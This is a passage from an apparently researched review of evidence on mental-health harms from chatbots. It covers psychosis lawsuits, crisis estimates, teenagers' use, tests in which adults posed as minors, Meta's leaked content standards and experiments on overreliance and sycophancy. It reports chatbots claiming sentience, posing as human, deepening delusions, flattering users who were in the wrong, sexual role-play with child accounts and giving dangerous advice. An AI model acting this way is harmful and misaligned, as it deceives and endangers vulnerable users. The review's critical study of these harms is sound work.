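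Mariah Hill and Garrett Works both allege in lawsuits that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Another plaintiff, who already had bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. It is probably easier to support a claim that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness than a claim that it caused a new one.

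Cause and effect are especially hard to separate in mania. Someone entering a manic episode may be awake at four in the morning with racing thoughts and nobody to talk to. A chatbot is always available, so a sudden rise in use may be an early symptom of the episode. The conversation could then make the episode worse, for example by keeping the person awake. To work out which came first, a clinician needs to know when the patient's sleep changed as well as when the long conversations began.

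Health records give some idea of how often clinicians notice such problems. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 (about 1 in 1,400) whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. The true rate could be much higher, because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots or record the answer. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed a delusion with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot made it worse.

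*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the analysis of 19 harmed users that JCOTS described. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in about 21% of its messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages might keep people talking, or they might just have more time to appear in longer conversations.

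### What the 2026 review found

Diel and colleagues searched five databases for research on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. They found 3,137 articles and included 119 in a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without combining the results into one estimate of an effect.

| Topic | Articles |
|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | 36 |
| Theoretical work on harms in general | 32 |
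| Using chatbots for mental health support | 29 |
| Overreliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 |

Only seven articles focused on psychosis, and Diel and colleagues call the topic "heavily conceptual and hypothetical". They expect research on it to concern rare clinical cases. The amount of press coverage is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers know.

Researchers have done more work on how chatbots respond to people in distress. Of the 29 articles on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots with invented cases, and only two examined real conversations between patients and chatbots. The chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when a message mentioned suicide. However, they sometimes judged a case more or less serious than professionals did, and some replies were inappropriate or potentially harmful. None of this measures how the replies affect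 people, and Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between bad replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched".

One study surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the view that distress leads people to chatbots, at least for common conditions. Suicide and psychosis are too rare for a study of this size to measure well.

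### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
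| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first figure is 0.15% of 800 million users. Bengio and colleagues' lower figure of 490,000 for psychosis or mania is based on an earlier total of 700 million users. Adding the three rows together could count the same person up to three times. The rows are also easy to mix up. Diel and colleagues apply the 0.15% to distress that includes both suicidal thoughts and delusions, but OpenAI counted these separately.

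OpenAI used software to detect these signs, and even a small error rate matters when a condition is rare. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 users who were not suicidal, those errors would account for about 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The software would also miss anyone who was suicidal but never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

Even an exact count would measure distress among users, not harm from the chatbot, because many of 800 million people will be suicidal for unrelated reasons such as illness, debt or bereavement. ChatGPT's replies may have made some of the 1.2 million worse, helped others, and made no difference to the rest.

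The same reasoning applies to deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Some would leave behind conversations about their plans, so we would expect dozens of such conversations whether or not ChatGPT raises the risk. If it raised the risk by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect the increase by counting lawsuits.

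OpenAI could help answer the question with data it already holds. Companies often release a new model or a memory feature to some users before others. If they choose the first users at random, researchers could compare signs of crisis in the two groups. The comparison could show whether a particular change made ChatGPT more dangerous, but not whether ChatGPT is safer than no chatbot.

### People who credit a chatbot with saving their lives

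Some users believe a companion app kept them alive. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Thirty of them, about 3%, reported that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. They weren't asked about this directly, so others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

Their testimony should be taken seriously, but it can't show how many lives Replika saved. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and someone who was talking to a chatbot at the time may credit it. The survey had no comparison group, such as similar students who called a friend or a helpline. It also covered only current users, which leaves out anyone who had quit after a bad experience and anyone who had died. Nothing in the survey justifies applying its 3% figure to everyone who ever opened an account, which would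 give 900,000 of Replika's 30 million reported users.

Replika has also changed since the students used it in 2021, when it combined an early language model with scripted replies. Scripts are less flexible but more predictable, which may help in a crisis. A company that cites the survey to support a current companion app would need to show that its own product responds at least as well.

Chatbots designed for mental health care have better evidence of benefit, but Diel and colleagues point out that studies of them usually involve clinical oversight or special safeguards. Much of the reported harm comes from people using general assistants on their own. A trial in which a supervised chatbot eases depression is therefore weak evidence about the risk to someone who confides in ChatGPT without supervision.

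## Children and teenagers

Much of the public concern about companion chatbots focuses on teenagers, largely because of the deaths that led to lawsuits. Those lawsuits involve few families, whereas surveys suggest that millions of minors have talked to a chatbot about their feelings. Most of these surveys cover general assistants or combine them with companion apps. Adults posing as children have tested both kinds of product.

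### How many minors use companions

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) is the source of the best-known figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates technology for families. Of those surveyed, 52% used companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily.

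The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika as examples. It also counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and listed chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" as one such use. A boy who had once talked to ChatGPT about a video game could reasonably have answered yes. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots, though he still thought many were using companions. A Pew Research Center survey later that year supports his suspicion, since 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and only 9% had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

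Estimates are much lower, and closer to each other, when researchers ask about a specific purpose. Robb and Mann found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also found 12% in *How Teens Use and View AI*, when they asked 1,458 teenagers in the same Pew survey whether they had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

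The newest of these US surveys, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), has a higher figure. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children surveyed. The table gives this survey's figures as shares of all children so that they can be compared with the others.

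| Survey | Ages | What it counted | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| | | Used one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| | | Used or saw one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| | | Used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
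| | | Ever got emotional support or advice from one | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or problems with AI | 32% |
| | | Did so at least weekly | 11% |
| | | Would turn to a chatbot first about feelings | 5% |

The 2025 and 2026 survey questions differed, so the results don't show that emotional use almost tripled. The 2026 survey asked about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which covers more than getting support. It also asked how often children did this, so a child who had done it once could answer "less than once a month" instead of having to decide whether it counted. Use may well have grown, but measuring by how much would require asking the same question again.

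Some even larger figures come from less representative samples. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. According to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the students attended schools in a programme run by the survey's organiser, a mental health charity. Those schools may differ from others. Gallup's finding that 33% had used AI as a companion comes from a survey that included people aged up to 22, so it isn't an estimate for minors.

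*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a UK survey in which 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots. Most used them for schoolwork and information, and a minority used them for conversation and advice.

### What teenagers say they get from them

Teenagers mostly give ordinary reasons for using companions. In the survey by Robb and Mann, users most often chose entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), followed by advice (18%) and constant availability (17%). Teenagers may also seek emotional support for everyday worries. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

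Some teenagers use chatbots to practise social skills. Of the companion users, 39% said they had applied in real life something they practised with a chatbot, most often how to start a conversation, but nobody checked whether their conversations went better. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, found that people also used companions to explore their identity and rehearse relationships. For example, a teenager who is unsure of their sexuality could practise talking about it with a chatbot before telling a parent.

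A survey by Myers and colleagues found that 65% of adolescents believed AI had helped them or a friend, while 9% reported harmful experiences with chatbots. The first figure includes help to friends, so it overstates how many believed AI had helped them personally. Neither figure measures the size of the benefits or harms.

For some young people, the alternative to a chatbot may be no support at all. In The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*, 12% of about 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% said one reason was that they had no one they trusted to confide in. The 65% appears to describe only the roughly 160 users, so it could easily be off by 7 percentage points. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* adds that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. This resembles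 the pattern in adults, whose mood improved after a chat even when their loneliness did not.

Few teenagers seem to have replaced their friends. Among companion users, 80% spent more time with friends than with chatbots, and 6% spent more time with chatbots. Two-thirds of all the teenagers found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends. But a third of users had at some point chosen to discuss something serious with a chatbot instead of a person. The 6% matter despite being few, because any serious displacement of friends would probably be concentrated among them.

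### What testers found when they posed as minors

Campaigners and journalists have posed as children to test what a chatbot will write to a child who asks for something dangerous, because surveys can't show this.

In 2025 the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published one of the larger tests. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes.

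| Type of harmful interaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self or harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Some characters engaged in sexual role-play with supposed children. One told a supposed 13-year-old how to stop taking antidepressants without a parent noticing, and others insisted they were human. Robb has also presented Common Sense Media findings that Meta's assistant produced harmful content and posed as a real person.

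General assistants failed tests too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds in 2025 and obtained material on self-harm, extreme dieting and drug use. The group's headline figure, that 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful, came from a separate test in which its researchers sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers, where the model had no registered user age to consider. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well ChatGPT protected users registered as children.

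Common Sense Media's own testers found that Character.AI, Nomi and Replika "easily" produced sexual material and dangerous advice, and one companion gave a recipe for napalm. Based on these tests, the group recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions.

A single case of a chatbot engaging in sexual role-play with an account registered to a child is enough to establish a defect. But a rate of one harmful interaction every few minutes doesn't show how often harm occurs in typical use, because the testers were looking for it. They chose the characters, steered the conversations, and kept going where a real child might have stopped.

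Meta made a similar objection in April 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. The newspaper had held hundreds of test conversations over several months. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s in a 30-day period. That is one response in 5,000, so a teenager who received 100 responses a week would see about one a year on average. But these responses were probably spread unevenly, with a few teenagers seeing many and most seeing none. Meta also chose the definition of sexual content and produced the figure itself.

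Teenagers' own reports suggest that unwelcome replies are fairly common, but few users get them often. In the survey by Robb and Mann, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and 6% felt this way frequently. In the 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age", and only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened. These questions cover anything from a swear word to a sexual advance. They also miss replies that a child enjoyed or did not recognise as inappropriate, which could include the most effective grooming.

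### Meta's internal guidelines

A failed test does not show whether the company tried to prevent the behaviour. Reuters partly answered this question for Meta on 14 August 2025, when it reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document set out which chatbot responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

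Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples were erroneous and contrary to the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or hold romantic conversations with them. It also limited which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026, it announced it would pause their access to all its AI characters while it built a new version.

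The document is strong evidence of what Meta was prepared to permit, and it makes the *Journal*'s findings harder to dismiss as a technical accident. It does not show how often such conversations took place. According to the standards, acceptable responses were not necessarily ideal ones.

### Why adolescence might raise the risk

Researchers have several reasons to expect chatbots to affect teenagers more than adults. Teenagers are especially sensitive to approval and rejection, and their impulse control is still developing. A chatbot that always approves may be more rewarding to a 14-year-old than to a 40-year-old, and harder to stop using. PhillyVoice's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026) adds that teenagers are still forming their identity, so they may be more likely to experience a simulated relationship as real. Early friendships also teach teenagers to handle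 disagreement and compromise, and a sycophantic chatbot gives them little practice at either.

*I am here for you* (2025) tested part of this theory in an experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children read two versions of a conversation in which a chatbot responded to an everyday social problem. In one version the chatbot used warm language and presented itself as a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was not human. The children rated the warm chatbot as more humanlike, trustworthy and emotionally close, but found both about equally helpful. They preferred the warm version more often than their parents did. Children who preferred it reported more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and friends.

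This supports the idea that warmth appeals particularly to adolescents, especially vulnerable ones. But the children read a transcript once and did not talk to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the appeal leads to dependence. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could test that for adults, but it did not include minors.

Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 27% trusted companions' advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of older teenagers. But younger children confide in AI less: in the 2026 survey, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a survey by RAND, a research organisation, people aged 18 to 21 were more likely than those aged 12 to 17 to ask chatbots for mental health advice. Younger teenagers may be more easily influenced in each conversation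 but have fewer of them, so we can't tell from age alone which group suffers more harm.

Teenagers who use AI more are also lonelier. In the 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. But "AI" included search summaries and homework tools, so the gap isn't specific to companionship. The survey's organisers also caution that loneliness may lead children to use AI more. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, gives a similar warning about her finding that students who used AI when distressed reported more suicidal thoughts and attempts.

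Few researchers have followed the same teenagers over time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, calls such evidence "especially limited" and cites the study of Chinese adolescents in which distress predicted later dependence on AI but not the reverse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link might run both ways. So the claim that companion chatbots harm adolescents' development still rests mostly on theory. A study of how chatbots affect a 13-year-old's adult relationships would take a decade, so a regulator may reasonably act on the claim before then, but should not describe the harm as measured.

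### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the limit. Minors could still use other features, including a new one called Stories, in which they make choices in a guided plot. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. It thus implicitly conceded that better filters might not be enough.

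Very little is known about what happened to the teenagers. Some complained online that they had lost a source of comfort, and others wrote that they were relieved someone had made them stop. Their posts, like the Replika posts of 2023, can't show how common either reaction was. Some teenagers may have passed as adults or moved to another chatbot.

Shortly before the ban took effect, 9% of American teenagers had ever used Character.AI, so the ban could directly affect only a minority. When Common Sense Media asked children in March 2026 which AI tool they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, and Character.AI was not among the main answers. Its absence can't be attributed to the ban without an earlier survey that asked the same question.

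The ban also lets researchers compare users who were 17 in November 2025, and lost open-ended chat, with those who had just turned 18 and kept it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so if the 17-year-olds became less lonely or saw more of their friends than the 18-year-olds did, the ban would be a likely explanation. Researchers would have to group users by their real age, including those who got around the ban, because the teenagers most determined to keep their companions may also have been the most dependent on them.

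## Uncritical trust in a companion's advice

People ask companion chatbots for advice on things like a strange rash or whether to leave a partner. Critics worry that users trust the answers too much because the chatbot is warm, patient and familiar. This worry is justified only if people follow the advice, follow it even when it is bad, and become less critical once they have a bond with the chatbot. There is good evidence that people follow the advice and some evidence that they accept bad advice, but very little evidence on whether a bond makes them less critical.

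Nearly all the evidence comes from general assistants, mainly GPT-4o, or from chatbots that researchers set up for an experiment. Only one of the studies below examined conversations from companion apps.

### Whether people follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to talk about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

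But so did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. A chat about hobbies also produces suggestions, and following one may only mean trying a new recipe. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said yes to seem cooperative. The 75.6% is therefore better evidence that people are open to a chatbot's suggestions than that chatbots direct their lives. The trial had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend.

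In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, participants followed serious advice almost as often as trivial advice. The researchers used software to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggestion was. Participants followed more than 60% of the suggestions with high or very high stakes. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. The researchers worry that users don't adjust their trust to the stakes.

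That would be a mistake only if the advice was often bad, and in this trial it rarely was. A separate program checked every reply and replaced any it judged harmful before the participant saw it. Without this filter, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial can therefore show that people follow advice that is mostly sound, but not how they respond to dangerous advice.

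Personalisation made a small difference. When the chatbot had participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers, 77.7% of them followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in commercial products, which may remember hundreds of conversations.

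Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups did not measurably differ. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Those who followed it may have been more motivated to change something. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether advice from AI is better than no advice.

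Other evidence suggests that trusting a chatbot's advice is often reasonable. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank replies without knowing who wrote them. The raters placed replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human reply, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But the raters judged only how good the advice looked. The study did not measure what happened to anyone who took it, and the researchers excluded posts about crises.

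### Whether people follow bad advice

To measure overreliance, researchers need advice they know is wrong, so most experiments use questions with checkable answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions. Participants who could consult an AI system answered less accurately than people who had no AI, even though they could also look things up. The paper also cites an experiment in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, which left them and others worse off.

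However, participants in an experiment by Landes and colleagues seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. This skepticism offers limited protection, because a language model can write a fluent justification for bad advice too.

None of these experiments involved a continuing relationship. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept no information between sessions, the second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

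After the last session, participants had to think of unusual uses for a paperclip. The researchers offered ten cents for each plausible use, up to twenty, and a further two dollars if all twenty were plausible. An AI assistant suggested twenty uses, of which ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured overreliance by counting the impossible suggestions each participant included in the final list.

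| Version of the chatbot | Extra impossible suggestions accepted | Extra plausible suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered earlier sessions | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.48 (p = 0.027) |
| Had a questionnaire profile | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) |

Both rows compare that version with the chatbot that kept no information. Personalisation did not measurably increase overreliance, and the 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, make an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten unlikely. Memory may have made people more willing to accept plausible suggestions, by 0.17 SD. Accepting a plausible suggestion is not a mistake, and this result could easily be due to chance because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made.

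The paperclip task is a weak test of trust in personal advice. Participants who did not expect to find twenty good uses lost nothing by adding doubtful ones, so they may have included suggestions they did not believe. At least one of the "impossible" uses is in fact possible, since a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle. And someone who copies a bad idea for using a paperclip might still think carefully before following a chatbot's advice to end a marriage.

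Participants' attitudes changed more clearly. They said they were more willing to take the chatbot's advice after each session, although the rise was small (about 0.08 SD per session). They also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the days passed. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the others to take advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise, rather than its knowledge of the user, may have put people off taking its advice.

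By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants became less comfortable asking people in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile of them. They suggest that a chatbot with a profile of the user feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend, but this explanation is speculative. Compared with the group whose chatbot kept no information, the profile group was significantly more comfortable asking experts, but not friends.

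Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that using one caused these changes. Participants spent five days thinking about boundaries, strained friendships and what they wanted from other people, which alone might make someone hesitate to ask a friend for help.

### Sycophancy and conflicts with other people

A chatbot can give bad advice by telling users they were right when they were not, even if its facts are correct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models do this and how it affects people.

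Cheng and colleagues first gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either on Reddit or in advice columns. Human answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The researchers report that the models did so 48% more. Their chart labels the 48% as a difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points. If so, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time. If the 48% is a relative increase, the rate was only about 58%. Either rate covers only replies that clearly took a side, and fewer than a third of the typical model's replies did.

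The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the act. In another test, the models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts. The human rate is zero by design, because the researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the user about half the time. The 51% shows that the models were poor judges of these posts, but the advice requests are better evidence that they favour the user.

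The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the rates may be higher or lower today.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects on users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, told to treat the user's actions as justified, or a critical version, told to treat them as unjustified. The table gives the third experiment's results, on scales of about seven points.

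| Outcome | Sycophantic minus critical | 95% confidence interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | +9% |
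| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | +13% |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair fell by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. One possible reason is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

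These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict can sway people after a single conversation, but weaker evidence that sycophancy makes people's judgment worse. The researchers compared a sycophantic chatbot only with one that condemned the user, not with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement, which suggests that a chatbot may need to object openly before a user notices disagreement. They had also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some of those who refused to apologise may have been right.

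The paper's title refers to "dependence", but the experiments measured only whether people expected to use the chatbot again, not emotional dependence. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants to find out whether they made peace with the other person. Akbulut and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with human interaction.

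In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants replies written by AI but told some of them that a person had written the replies. Participants trusted the replies less when they were labelled as AI, but were influenced by them just as much. This counts against regulators' hope that reminding users they are talking to a machine will make them more careful. Users who notice that a chatbot is flattering them may also still be influenced by it. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected.

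In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng questions the comparison with human advice, since people are often sycophantic too, and adds that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The objection is especially relevant to companion chatbots. Strangers on a Reddit forum that exists to judge people are probably harsher than a friend, so a chatbot could be much more agreeable than those strangers but only slightly more agreeable than a friend. This affects only the estimate of how sycophantic models are, not the experiments on users.

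It is less clear whether flattery makes people act on advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. A later, exploratory analysis found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them, but the researchers had not assigned the flattery at random.

### Whether a bond makes people less critical

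A few experiments have tested elements of a bond, such as a warm tone. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of the questions wrongly. For half of the participants, the researchers rewrote the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening compliment on the question. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, even though they could check the answers on the web.

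Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended more on their habits than on its warmth. Some looked up every answer and others never did, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. The questions were trivia, and a correct answer earned ten pence, so people may have taken less care than they would with a medical decision. However, participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, so the experiment may understate the effect of a companion app's much stronger displays of affection.

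In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) found something similar with 61 community health workers in rural India. The workers preferred a chatbot that gave advice through stories about other health workers, but they often trusted it even when it was wrong. Their least favourite version used the formal voice of the health department, but they were better at spotting its mistakes. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people were keener to use an extroverted AI adviser than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse guidance. These results suggest that user ratings are a poor way to choose a safe style.

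The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest otherwise. In one, whether a reply sounded like a close friend or a machine had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. Tone may matter more when people are unsure of a fact than when they are judging their own behaviour, because they already have an opinion about that. The verdict in the replies may also have been so clear that tone made little difference.

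A chatbot's friendly tone is different from a user's bond with it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot and reported relying slightly more on warm chatbots than on cold ones. The researchers did not test whether participants would accept bad advice.

Evidence from people who are already attached is mostly descriptive. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, the analysis of donated Character.AI and Replika conversations, counts letting the chatbot make important judgments as a sign of overreliance. The researchers found users who had lost confidence in their own judgment. The conversations can't show whether the bond caused this, since people who doubt themselves may be more likely to seek a companion that reassures them. It is also often unclear whether the advice was bad. The researchers point out that studies of decision-making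 can define overreliance as accepting a wrong answer, but emotional support has no such standard.

No known trial has varied both people's attachment to a chatbot and the quality of its advice. A trial would need to vary both to show whether attachment makes people less critical, because it could make them listen more without having that effect. Suppose that unattached people accept 60% of good advice and 20% of bad advice. If attachment raises these figures to 75% and 35%, the gap is still 40 percentage points. If it raises them to 75% and 50%, the gap shrinks to 25 points, and people have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Attached users take more bad advice in both cases, so a company whose chatbot often gives bad advice can't defend it by showing that attached users are as discerning as anyone else.

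Researchers could run such a trial safely by using advice that does no harm when it is wrong. They could randomly assign people to a warm or cold chatbot for a month, then have it give good and bad tips about, say, houseplants or packing a suitcase, and record which tips people used. They would need to keep sycophancy constant, because the model that Kirk and colleagues used became more sycophantic as they made it warmer. Otherwise a difference between the groups might be due to flattery rather than the bond.

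## Influence on political views

People who take a companion chatbot's advice on their health or marriage may also listen to it on immigration or taxes. A companion could argue openly for a political position, or its owner could instruct it to slip arguments into ordinary conversations. It could also reinforce a user's views by repeating them. Users of apps such as Character.AI could create a character with an ideology for others to talk to.

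No known study has measured the political views of companion app users, or compared people attached to a chatbot with people who aren't. The experiments below used general assistants or chatbots that researchers had set up. The only evidence from companion apps comes from tests of what the apps write and a count of extremist characters.

### Open argument

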